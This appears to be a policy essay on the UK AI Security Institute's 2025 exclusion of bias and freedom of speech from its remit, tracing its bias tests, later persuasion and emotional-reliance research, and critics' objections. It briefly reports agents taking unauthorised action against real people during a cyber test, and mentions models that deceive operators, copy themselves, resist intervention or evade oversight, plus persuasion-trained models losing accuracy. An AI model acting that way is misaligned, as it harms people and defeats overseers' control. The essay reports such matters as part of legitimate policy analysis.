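# The removal of bias and freedom of speech from the UK AI Security Institute's remit

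## The UK AI Security Institute and the statement of February 2025

The AI Security Institute is a research body inside the UK government. Its staff test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and brief ministers and allied governments on the dangers they find. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave it its present name on 14 February 2025. A UK government press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the Institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

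Ministers set the Institute's remit and no Act of Parliament fixes it, so they could change it by press release. But someone still has to test AI systems for unfair treatment of groups of people or harm to public debate, and someone needs the power to make companies and public offices fix the problems those tests find. The government did not say that day who would do either.

### Status, money and powers

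The Institute's main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers give the Institute's staff access to models before public release. The staff might, for example, try to bypass the safeguards that should stop a model from helping with a cyber-attack, and they work with the developer on any weaknesses they find. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Rough (2026) calls the Institute the first state-sponsored organisation devoted to the safety of advanced AI in the public interest, and describes its primary role as testing new models before and after release. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) reported in its 2025–26 accounts that the Institute had tested more than 30 models. The Institute was part of DSIT until July 2026, when the government broke up the department and moved the Institute to the Cabinet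 Office (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*).

Ministers describe the Institute's work broadly. In July 2025 an MP asked how it differed from the Alan Turing Institute, another national research body. The junior minister Feryal Clark replied that it existed to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", and also mentioned research into ways of reducing them (Clark (2025), *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*). She didn't specify or exclude any kind of risk, but the word "advanced" limits her answer in practice. A fraud-scoring model in a benefits office and face-matching software in a police van are both AI, but nobody would call either a frontier model, and the Institute would probably have had little to do with them under its old name or its new one.

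In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, the speech announcing the new name, Kyle called the Institute the largest government team in the world working on AI's capabilities and risks. The Institute has over 100 technical staff and gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, plus priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. DSIT set aside £240 million for it within a research settlement that runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year if the sum covers all four years. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026), HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million without stating the period it covers.

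None of this gives the Institute authority over developers. It cannot demand a model, fine a company or delay a release. Kyle presented this as an advantage in Munich, where he assured his audience that the testing was no barrier to market access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the Institute's access to models depends on the companies' goodwill. It also describes an interruption to that access in autumn 2026, when, according to Politico, the White House asked the leading developers to keep new models from the Institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The Institute regained access after 17 days. On 12 October, ministers confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the Institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with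 the developers and the US government.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the country's protections. Twelve days later, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking AI companies to be transparent, and he offered them the Institute's expertise for independent evaluation of their models, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

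Enforcement belongs to regulators, each with its own statutes to apply:

- The Information Commissioner's Office polices data protection law.
- The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the Equality Act 2010 in Great Britain.
- Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act and can fine an online service up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue.

Parliament created none of them with AI in mind. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that no single body co-ordinates the regulation of AI, and that the gaps will leave some people with no redress. The UK also has no general AI law. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but Rough found in October 2026 that the government had not done so. The government had taken powers in the Crime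 and Policing Act 2026 to make AI safety regulations, chiefly about illegal AI-generated content, but had not yet used them.

### Bias and the two meanings of "freedom of speech"

Bias here means a systematic difference in how an AI system treats different groups of people, or in how well it works for them. One common cause, according to Rough, is training data that includes few people from some group, which leads the model to make more mistakes about that group's members. Her example is a diagnostic tool that is less effective for minority ethnic patients. A doctor who relies on such a tool will make worse decisions about those patients, and may never notice because the tool's average accuracy can still look good.

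The Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination on the basis of nine protected characteristics, including race, sex, age and disability. Bias is a broader concept. A tool that works less well for people in rural postcodes is biased, but a rural applicant would have no claim under the Act on that ground alone. A claim would also require, for instance, that the pattern put one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage.

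"Bias" can also mean political bias, as when people complain that a chatbot leans left or right. Kyle seems to have had the treatment of groups in mind, since he put "bias" next to "discrimination" in his speech and pointed to a government programme on fairness ten days later. The press release has neither clue near the word, so someone reading only that document could take it either way.

"Freedom of speech" is harder, because the term covers two almost opposite worries. One is that someone will use AI to suppress lawful speech, as when a platform's automated filter deletes legal posts or officials use a model to pick out critics. The other is that AI-made falsehoods will distort debate, as when a fabricated recording of a candidate circulates just before an election. Removing falsehoods can also suppress lawful speech, because whoever removes them will sometimes misjudge what is false.

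The February 2025 statement can be read in two ways, and ministers never said which they meant. The difference affects what the Institute gave up. Kyle may have been promising that a government laboratory would not police opinion, which few people would object to, or he may have been taking research on AI-made disinformation out of the focus of the government's best-equipped AI testers.

### What the renaming added

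Most of what Kyle announced on 14 February added to the Institute's work. A new criminal misuse team would research crimes that AI makes easier, together with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The government said the team would look for ways, among other subjects, to stop abusers from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Kyle told the Munich audience that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that traces such images, had seen reports of AI-generated material quadruple in a year. Earlier that month, the government had said it would make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for producing such images.

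Kyle also tied the Institute more closely to defence and cyber agencies. It would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, to assess "dual-use" scientific capabilities, such as chemistry or biology that can be used to make either vaccines or weapons. On cyber-attacks, it would build on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise and work alongside the Laboratory for AI Security Research. He instructed it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed, and said that allies, but not the public, would see the results.

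It is difficult to tell how much of this was new. In Munich, Kyle used the future tense to describe the partnership with the defence laboratory. But in a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the Institute's scientists "collaborate closely" with the laboratory, as if the partnership were already under way.

These announcements use "security" broadly. The term covers fraud and child abuse as well as weapons, and Kyle also retained the risk that people lose control of AI systems altogether. The remit therefore still includes harm to private individuals when criminals cause it, but not unfair treatment by a lawfully operated system.

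### How the government worded the exclusion

Kyle and his department stated the exclusion four times in ten days. The speech and the press release came on 14 February. Kyle repeated the exclusion on 24 February in *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a written statement to the House of Commons that the government also made in the Lords. The letter to Onwurah included it too.

| Text | On bias and speech | On what was changing | Where bias would go instead |
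|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle, Munich speech, 14 February | Staff are "not looking into freedom of speech" and "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" | The change matches what "most people would expect" of such a body | Nothing named |
| UK government, press release, 14 February | The Institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" | A "reset" and a "renewed focus", but the work "won't change" | Nothing named |
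| Kyle, written statement, 24 February | The work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination" | The name reflects priorities the staff "have always focussed on" | Fairness Innovation Challenge; AI assurance |
| Kyle, letter to Onwurah, 24 February | The Institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech" | The change fits "public expectations" | Fairness Innovation Challenge; AI assurance |

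The government gave two accounts of the Institute's remit, one in which it was changing and one in which it was staying the same. The press release announced what the Institute would do from now on, but it also quoted Kyle saying that the work would not change and Ian Hogarth, the Institute's chair, saying that its focus had been on security "from the start". In the written statement, Kyle described what the Institute had been doing all along, which made the renaming a correction rather than a change of purpose. The government did not move steadily from the first account to the second. The speech, given on the first day, was already in the present tense, and the letter, sent on the last, went back to "will not focus".

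Officials probably worked from two drafts, which would explain the difference between the letter and the statement without a change of mind. The passage in the letter repeats the press release almost word for word, including the phrase about building up "a scientific basis of evidence", whereas the statement takes its line about deciding what counts as bias from the speech. Even so, Kyle gave Parliament as a whole and the chair of the committee that scrutinised his department slightly different accounts of the Institute on the same day.

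Taken literally, the speech and the statement leave more room for testing than the press release and the letter do. A body that does not *decide what counts* as bias may still measure it. Its scientists could give a model the same job application under two different names, report how far the answers diverge, and leave it to ministers or courts to say whether the difference is acceptable, although choosing which difference to measure already takes some judgement about which ones matter. Under the wording of the press release and the letter, the institute does not *focus on* bias, so it has less reason to run the experiment at all.

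None of the four wordings is a ban. "Focus" and "centre on" describe emphasis, so an Institute researcher could have had a side project on biased outputs without contradicting any of them. The letter's wording is in one respect the broadest, because "issues such as" presents the two subjects it names as examples, and Kyle did not list the others.

By 24 February, Kyle was telling Parliament where his department would deal with bias. Both of that day's texts cite the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a DSIT scheme that supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems against stated standards. Kyle presented these as the department's work on both excluded subjects, but as he described them, neither concerns freedom of speech, and he named no other programme that does.

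The boldest claim in any of the texts is the word "always" in the written statement. It covers the Institute's first fifteen months and is hard to reconcile with the founding paper of 2023, in which the government listed societal impacts, including biased outputs, as part of the Institute's work.

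## What the Institute did about bias and social harms before and after the change

Kyle's word "always" fits what the Institute published better than what the government had planned for it. Its staff reported two tests for bias, both in February 2024, when they were already turning to other social harms. Kyle renamed the Institute a year later.

### The plans of November 2023

Michelle Donelan, Kyle's Conservative predecessor, presented the founding paper to Parliament. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas that the Institute's early evaluations would "likely" cover:

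- **Dual-use capabilities:** how far a model could help someone commit cyber crime, acquire weapons or run a large disinformation campaign.
- **Societal impacts:** harms that existing systems already cause and that would probably grow as more people used AI.
- **System safety and security:** how easily an attacker could get round a model's safeguards.
- **Loss of control:** whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human attempts to intervene.

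Under societal impacts, the department listed psychological impacts, privacy harms, manipulation and persuasion, "biased outputs and reasoning", effects on democracy and trust in institutions, and "systemic discrimination". It did not define "systemic discrimination", but presumably meant disadvantage that builds up when many organisations rely on similar models, so that a job applicant rejected by one employer's software is also rejected by the next employer's.

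The Institute was to look for these harms before and after a model's release, partly by studying usage data and incident reports. The checks after release are important for bias. Testers can find beforehand that a model gives men and women different advice, but the damage depends on who asks for the advice and whether they follow it.

The department also suggested that the Institute might build tools to analyse training data for bias. Such a tool would look for causes of bias, such as a shortage of examples from one group, whereas an output test detects only the resulting bias. It would need access to the training data, which the leading companies' pledge of access to their systems did not necessarily cover. The Institute has never announced such a tool on its blog.

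The department named outside bodies whose work the Institute would build on for only one of the four areas, societal impacts. These were the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (a government unit), the Ada Lovelace Institute (an independent research body), the Alan Turing Institute, and two research programmes, Bridging Responsible AI Divides and Responsible AI UK. Elsewhere in the paper, the department said that the Institute would concentrate on research that others could not or did not do. These two commitments were in tension. Bias was a listed priority, but it was also the subject on which the most other organisations were working, so a director short of staff could have dropped it under that rule.

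The founding paper does not mention freedom of speech. The nearest subjects are disinformation, trust in institutions, and a proposal to study "filter bubbles", in which a personalised assistant shows its user only agreeable views. All of these concern AI distorting public debate. Nobody had planned for the Institute to study the suppression of lawful speech or to decide what people may say. If Kyle meant in 2025 that the Institute would not police opinion, he ruled out something the government had never asked it to do.

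The paper covered frontier models and also narrow AI, built for one specific task, if it had "high potential for harm", so a benefits office's fraud model might have qualified. In practice, the Institute chose what to test largely by the computing power used in training and the number of people who would be able to use the model. The narrow models in its later posts are for biology.

### Two tests for bias

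The AI Safety Institute described both of its bias tests in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, published on 9 February 2024. Staff had prepared the tests as demonstrations for the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where Rishi Sunak's government launched the Institute.

One test dealt with representative bias, or how a system portrays groups of people. Bianchi and colleagues had shown in 2023 that image generators reproduce stereotypes and sometimes exaggerate them beyond real differences between groups. The Institute's staff gave the same prompts to a newer and wider range of models, both open and closed, and took the first 12 images from each. Image quality had improved, but the stereotypes remained. In some cases the prompt "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces, apparently because the models associated poverty so strongly with other ethnic groups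 that this overrode the word "white" in the prompt.

The other test was new, and concerned allocative bias, which affects who gets jobs, money or other opportunities. It worked as follows:

1. Staff wrote profiles of teenagers with various school interests, hobbies and personalities.
2. They varied the teenager's sex, or the parents' occupations as a stand-in for social class.
3. They had a language model play the teenager's friend, as some apps do, and recommend a main career on the basis of what it had learned about them.
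4. They compared the recommendations.

The Institute gave figures for one teenager, who liked French and history. When the parents were affluent, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended becoming a diplomat 13% of the time and a historian 74%.

That is a very large gap. The researchers could also attach expected earnings to each recommendation, which makes the design better than that of many bias tests. Those tests ask a model to complete a loaded sentence and leave the reader to guess whether anyone would be worse off. The set-up was realistic, because a chatbot that talks to a teenager for months will learn what the parents do for a living.

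However, the result is weak evidence about AI models in general. The Institute didn't name the model or say how many times it ran the test, and one striking profile may not be typical. It reported that advice also differed by sex but gave no figures. The only difference it quantified was by class, which is not a protected characteristic. It acknowledged that the summit demonstrations were meant to show policymakers the state of the field and were not robust research.

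### The turn away from bias in 2024

The Institute announced its change of direction in the same document, saying it would build on the bias work by studying how people use AI in practice. It would place "a particular focus" on psychological and epistemic impacts, meaning effects on people's minds and beliefs. It now described its societal impacts work as measuring how much interacting with AI affects people and which tasks they use it for. The new description left out bias and discrimination, which had been two of the six subjects under that heading three months earlier.

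A bias test checks whether a model treats some people worse than others. The Institute was moving towards testing how a model affects anyone who uses it. This kind of test would catch a chatbot that manipulates everyone equally, which a bias test would miss.

Staffing may have contributed to this. In October 2023, the government announced Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on algorithmic bias at Twitter, as a research director. By February she was no longer taking up the role. Hogarth (2024) explained in *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report as chair, that she and the Institute would find other ways to collaborate, partly so that she could concentrate on other projects. He also announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead the work on societal impacts. It's not surprising that a team led by a cognitive scientist ran experiments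 on how people respond to machines, although nobody has said that the appointment caused the change.

The Institute was also small. It had about two dozen researchers in February 2024 and said it could not evaluate every model that companies released. Its first technical results, published that May, covered cyber-attacks, chemistry, biology, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and safeguards, but not social harms.

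The AI Security Institute's blog index, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists 25 posts between February 2024 and the renaming. Only one is plainly a study of social effects, a September 2024 survey on whether people want AI to behave more like a human. In October 2024 the Institute also invited outside researchers to apply for grants of up to £200,000 for work on "systemic AI safety". The scheme continued after the renaming, and the Institute named 20 recipients in April 2025.

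None of the almost 100 posts on the Institute's blog up to late October 2026 mentions bias or discrimination in its title or summary. This isn't conclusive, because the post that contains the career-advice test doesn't mention bias in its summary either, and the Institute publishes only some of its results and keeps its methods confidential. Its staff may well have run other bias tests and sent the findings to developers privately, but neither the public nor a regulator reading the blog would know.

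By February 2025 the Institute had published one replication and one promising experiment, and had then moved on under the government that first gave it the job. The February statement therefore did not shut down a large programme, but it removed the possibility of returning to the subject. The career-advice test needs no human volunteers, and once the profiles exist, a computer can quickly run it on any new model. If the Institute had run the test with the same profiles on every model it examined, it could have shown whether the bias was shrinking and which developers were doing best, and it could have warned developers of problems before release. Outsiders can test only the models that companies let them use, usually after those models are public.

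### The research agenda of May 2025

Three months after the renaming, the Institute set out its priorities. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* has six domains of risk:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems
- societal resilience
- human influence

Bias is not one of them. The Institute said it prioritised risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI particularly worsens, and that a government research body is best placed to tackle. Even apart from Kyle's statement, bias fits these criteria poorly. It is widespread and can be severe for someone wrongly refused work or benefits, but it occurs in old and simple systems as well as in frontier models, and universities can study much of it without access to secrets. But the same could be said of some research on chatbots' emotional effects,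 and the Institute kept that research.

Its human influence team studies whether AI can persuade, deceive or subtly steer people, mostly through experiments with volunteers. In one study, a detective tries to work out another player's gender by chatting with them, while the other player either tells the truth or lies. A human or a chatbot can play either role, which lets the researchers measure how well the chatbot passes for human, reads intentions and deceives. The study also aimed to find out whether some groups of people are easier for AI to deceive than others. The Institute therefore still did some work on differences between groups, but it concerned their vulnerability to deception rather than how the model treats them.

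The Institute also planned to return to career advice, this time as part of an evaluation of whether asking AI for advice on health, relationships or careers improves or harms users' wellbeing. In 2023 its staff had asked whether a model would give a richer teenager better career advice than a poorer one. A wellbeing study could miss that difference, because a teenager who never hears that diplomacy is an option may still be content with the advice.

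Societal resilience was new for 2025. The team would use data, interviews and field observation to track how businesses, organisations and individuals use AI, and look for large-scale risks. It would concentrate on the sectors that matter most in people's lives, particularly where people meet AI in ways they "cannot necessarily control or consent to". This fits a benefit claimant whose file goes through a fraud model, but the agenda gives different examples of risk: excessive reliance on AI, unstable markets, unreliable outputs that endanger health or security, job losses, failures in critical infrastructure and the mass spread of AI-generated content. A researcher on the team could probably justify a study of unequal treatment in one of these sectors, but the agenda does not require one.

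### Persuasion, voters and emotional reliance

The Institute's largest published social research study, on political persuasion, appeared in *Science* on 4 December 2025, almost ten months after the renaming. Across three experiments, almost 77,000 people discussed political issues with language models. The researchers used 19 models and 707 issues, and measured how far people's attitudes moved compared with a control group's.

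To find out what makes a model persuasive, the researchers first looked at size. They gave a set of open-source models the same conversational training, so that differences between them would come from size, and also tested commercial models, whose developers keep their training methods secret. Larger models were more persuasive in both sets. But further training aimed specifically at persuasion made more difference than size, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). With that training, a small open-source model could match a much larger and more expensive one. A campaign or a hostile state would therefore not need a frontier model or the co-operation of a company that makes one.

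Models were most persuasive when instructed to fill the conversation with facts and information, but this instruction also made their claims less accurate, and the most persuasive models lost the most accuracy. Training models to persuade also reduced their accuracy. Such a system would easily mislead readers who judge an argument by how much evidence it seems to offer. However, the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, and people who haven't agreed to listen are probably harder to persuade.

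The Institute also studied how voters look for information themselves. It surveyed nearly 2,500 UK voters and found that 32% of those who used chatbots, an estimated 13% of eligible voters, had consulted one about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In a separate experiment, some people researched political issues with a chatbot and others with an ordinary internet search. Both groups ended up believing more true statements and fewer false ones, and the size of the change was almost the same in each. The Institute acknowledged that other studies had reached less reassuring results.

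These two projects help to settle what the exclusion of "freedom of speech" meant in practice. Research on how AI-made falsehoods affect public debate carried on, and the Institute publicised it. This fits the narrower reading, that Kyle was promising officials would not judge people's opinions, much better than the reading that he wanted the Institute to stop studying this subject. The work was also limited in a way that suited the narrower reading, since the researchers measured what people believed after a conversation and did not ask any platform to take anything down.

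Emotional reliance on AI also became a substantial subject of the Institute's research. In a survey of 2,028 people chosen to match the UK population, a third had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. Eight per cent of respondents did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. If the sample is sound, the daily users alone would number in the millions nationally. The researchers also followed a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, a service offering artificial companions. The forum normally had about 33 posts an hour, but during one outage the rate rose to more than 30 times the average, and many users described anxiety, low mood, restlessness or lost sleep. People who post in such a forum are probably among the most attached users, so their reactions are weak evidence about the average user.

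The report's chapter on these subjects still has the 2023 heading, "Societal impacts". Its third topic is AI agents in finance. The researchers examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI systems to financial services. They found that new tools increasingly let the AI act, for example by transferring assets, while earlier ones mostly let it read and analyse. The Institute explained that it selects social impacts closely tied to growth in AI capabilities and leaves aside more diffuse economic or environmental effects. Persuasion meets that criterion because larger models are more persuasive. The Institute's published work doesn't show whether bias also meets it, because the Institute never reported a follow-up to its career-advice test on later models.

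Later posts described similar work. In April 2026 the human influence team reported that how a user phrases a message affects how sycophantic the model is (how readily it flatters or agrees). In June it released a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, covering five languages and both text and speech.

Set against the six subjects of 2023, the Institute's announced work looks like this:

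| Subject in the founding paper | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Biased outputs and reasoning | Image test and career-advice test | None announced |
| Systemic discrimination | None announced | None announced |
| Psychological impacts | Survey on human-like AI | Surveys and trials on emotional reliance |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Demonstration of a convincing fake social media persona | Persuasion experiments; deception game; sycophancy |
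| Democracy and trust in institutions | None announced beyond the fake persona | Study of voters' use of chatbots |
| Privacy harms | None announced | International test of AI agents that included leaks of sensitive information |

Most of the Institute's social programme therefore began after it was renamed. It has done more on persuasion, voters and emotional reliance since then than it had published before, and the only two subjects on which it has announced nothing since are the two about unequal treatment. Kyle's assurance that the work "won't change" was misleading in an unexpected way, because the social research that survived grew considerably.

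### The remit in late 2026

In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute's *About* page still listed human influence and societal resilience among its research areas. Its public output has since shifted towards other dangers. None of the 18 blog posts between the June test and the end of October is mainly about a social harm. They cover hacking, biology, the supervision of AI agents and the Institute's own tools and partnerships. One discloses that during a routine cyber test, agents under the Institute's supervision took sustained action, without permission, against real people and organisations. The Institute therefore has urgent work to do on its own security, so a few months with little published social research may not mean much.

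Ministers' announcements that autumn also dealt with AI systems escaping human control. Under measures the Cabinet Office published on 12 October, the Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how the country should respond to serious incidents involving AI agents. Ministers would consider how to identify and report near misses, and whether to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to better protect hospitals and utilities if an AI system evades human oversight.

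Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, discussed social harms in a speech the same day. He said the government's responsibility "begins with protecting people from new social harms" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). His examples were a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and a social media ban for under-16s. He presented both as things ministers had achieved through the law. He described the Institute's job as the technical one of understanding how advanced systems behave and helping to shape standards for them. He did not include unequal treatment by AI systems in his examples of social harm or in his description of the Institute's job.

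On 29 November the Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks. Burnham read what he called two of the key passages to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question prime ministers, and the MP Liam Byrne published the transcript (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). In the first passage, the directors wrote that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence that this speeds up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. In the second, they warned that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

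Burnham responded by giving the Institute more to do. It was to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and the Prime Minister's Office said he was opening its expertise to other countries. He told the committee that humans must stay in control of AI, that developers must be open about risks, that independent experts must be able to check their work, and that AI must be a force for good. The last principle could include fair treatment, but he explained it as keeping powerful models in the hands of good actors.

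Outside commentators were by then asking whether the Institute's role was still appropriate. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an October article for *The House* magazine, Taylor (2026) described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. The Institute depends on companies for access, which may be harder to keep if it becomes associated with demands for binding rules.

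Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed a wider role for the Institute, arguing that access to unreleased models is too fragile to rely on and that the Institute should help build up Britain's AI assurance industry. The Institute already gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and other countries' institutes use it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wanted Inspect to become the industry's standard tool. They also wanted the Institute to help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, so that the national accreditation service could certify those firms. They accepted that this would go beyond the remit of a security research body and would take "a conscious political decision", and they warned against overstretching the technical staff.

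Their argument is about markets and national resilience, and they do not propose a return to bias testing. But assurance is one of the two areas to which Kyle assigned work on bias in February 2025. If ministers took the advice, the Institute would be helping to set standards for an industry that is supposed to test for bias, which ministers had told the Institute not to focus on. Ministers would also have to decide whether those standards should cover bias.

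## The government's reasons and the critics' objections

By the time Kyle excluded bias, the Institute had gone a year without reporting a test for it. He could therefore say he was only describing the Institute as it was, while his critics had to rely mainly on what the previous government had promised. Ministers also argued that other bodies would deal with bias, that the public expected a security institute, and that the state needed specialists to test for weapons risks. Some critics cared mostly about bias, and others about military AI or economic growth. Several suspected that Kyle was trying to please the Trump administration.

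### Whether the Institute had changed

Shortly before the Munich speech, Kyle gave his plainest explanation in an interview that Brooksl reported for the broadcaster ITN. He said he was changing the name because he wanted "to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". In his first six or seven months in office, he said, he had watched the Institute's staff examine whether new models could help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and work with the companies to reduce those dangers before release. By his account, the new name corrected a misleading impression left by the old one.

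Critics pointed to commitments made in 2023. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Rishi Sunak's promise, as Prime Minister, that the Institute would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme. Meyer's (2025) Fortune article, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, added a more recent example. The Institute had invited grant applications for research on how AI might manipulate public opinion, or reinforce social biases when transport or emergency services use it. This was apparently the scheme that opened in October 2024, four months before Kyle's announcement. Inviting applications doesn't show that the research was done, but the offer of funding strongly suggests that the Institute had some interest in bias.

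One critic, Ayesha Bhatti, agreed with the government about the Institute's focus. Bhatti is a policy head at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI. She wrote in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that the Institute's focus "has always been primarily on extreme risks". In her view, the main news was that it would no longer even commit to considering bias or disinformation. Her account seems about right. Hogarth's claim that the focus had been on security from the start is defensible, because a focus leaves room for other work. Kyle's assurance that nothing would change is harder to defend, since he had just withdrawn a commitment.

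A year later, the government's account had shifted. On 25 February 2026, Chi Onwurah asked Narayan, the AI minister, why the Institute's name had changed. According to the uncorrected transcript, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he replied that AI increasingly had implications for national security, and that the Institute had "increasingly concentrated its work" on them. In this account the Institute had changed over time, and Narayan did not repeat the earlier claim that it had always had this focus. His answer is weak evidence of what Kyle intended, because the decision was made before Narayan took office and he warned that his information was second-hand.

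The Institute also changed its website. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), Mando Rachovitsa, who teaches human rights law at the University of Nottingham, compared the Institute's public wording before and after the renaming. Rachovitsa found that the Institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and had moved away from references to "unequal outcomes" and to harm to individual welfare. This doesn't prove that the Institute's work changed, since an organisation might revise its website just to clarify its purpose, but it does suggest that the new management no longer wanted to make some of the commitments in the old wording.

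Rachovitsa went further and wrote that the Institute now focuses only on security risks. She was right that unequal treatment had disappeared from its announced work, but the Institute continued to publish on other social harms. Its study of political persuasion came out about two weeks after her article, and its report that December still had a chapter on "Societal impacts".

### Whether anyone else would deal with bias

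Meyer asked the government who might monitor bias in AI now that the Institute would not, but had received no reply when he published on the day of the announcement.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, objected mainly to the removal of bias. The journalist Mark Say quoted a long statement by its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Birtwistle accepted that addressing national security risks is an essential duty of government, and he praised the plan to act on criminal misuse. But he was worried that Kyle had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, leaving out harms that the government had earlier promised to tackle through it. "It's unclear if there's still a plan to meaningfully address them", he said.

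Birtwistle also said that the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, treats harms from bias, discrimination and privacy loss as well established. Kyle had cited the same report in Munich for its warning that dangers may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He called the possible loss of control catastrophic while admitting that its full extent was unknown. Kyle could reasonably rank an uncertain catastrophe above a proven but smaller harm, but he never said that he was doing so or how he had weighed the two.

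Ten days later Kyle cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge and his department's assurance work, which partly answered Birtwistle. There is also a sound argument for handling bias elsewhere. Whether a hiring tool is unfair depends on the job, the applicants and how the employer uses the scores, and someone testing a general-purpose model in a laboratory can't see any of these. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can also enforce the Equality Act against employers, while the Institute has no enforcement powers.

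Kyle gave a different argument, about who should judge. He said the Institute's staff were scientists and "not politicians – nor should they be". People disagree about what fair treatment requires, and a government laboratory that settled the question would be making a political decision. But weapons testing raises a similar difficulty. Scientists can report how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous experiment, but someone else has to decide how much help is too much. If that division of responsibility works for biological risks, it could also work for bias.

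Ministers' later answers didn't clarify the division of labour. In November 2025 an MP asked what the department was doing to establish standard tests for bias in datasets, and whether it would set requirements for the quality of training data. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that existing laws already apply to AI, and that the government supports regulators and had run the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He announced no standard test or requirement. In a very similar answer on algorithmic bias, reproduced on the Parallel Parliament website as *Artificial Intelligence*, the department added that the AI Security Institute "complemented" this work by assessing models' safeguards with the companies. Kyle had referred to the department's programmes rather than the Institute, but the department was now citing the Institute's work. Most safeguards exist to stop a model from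 helping with something dangerous, so testing them wouldn't show whether the model marks down women's job applications.

The Alan Turing Institute was another candidate. Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the Lords in September 2025 that there were "much broader questions" than the testing of new models, that these lay beyond what happens inside government, and that this was why the Turing Institute's work on some of them mattered (Parallel Parliament, 2025). But two months earlier Clark had confirmed that Kyle wanted to shift the Turing Institute's remit towards national security, defence and sovereignty. The Turing Institute is independent and could in principle have resisted. If bias was one of Vallance's broader questions, though, he was relying on a body that his own Secretary of State was steering in the same direction as the AI Security Institute.

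If responsibility for AI is divided, someone also has to check for gaps. When Onwurah asked Narayan whether the government had completed an analysis of gaps in AI regulation, he said he hadn't seen a single analysis covering all of AI. He said he would "hope" that the equalities regulator looked at harm from AI alongside other sources of discrimination. Birtwistle had asked for a plan a year earlier, but the minister for AI was still describing separate responsibilities and could not confirm that together they covered everything.

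### What the public expected

In Munich and in his letter to Onwurah, Kyle had given public expectations as a reason for the change. In SC UK's *More Than a Name*, a government spokesperson said the Institute was now "precisely where the British public expects it to be". Birtwistle disagreed, saying that narrowing the focus was "out of step with what the public wants and expects". None of them cited a survey on the point.

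In December 2024, DSIT published the latest wave of its own yearly survey of attitudes to data and AI, which had more than 5,000 respondents. *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'* (Trendall, 2024) reported the survey's conclusion that concerns dominated public perceptions of AI. A minister could use that finding to justify almost any kind of testing.

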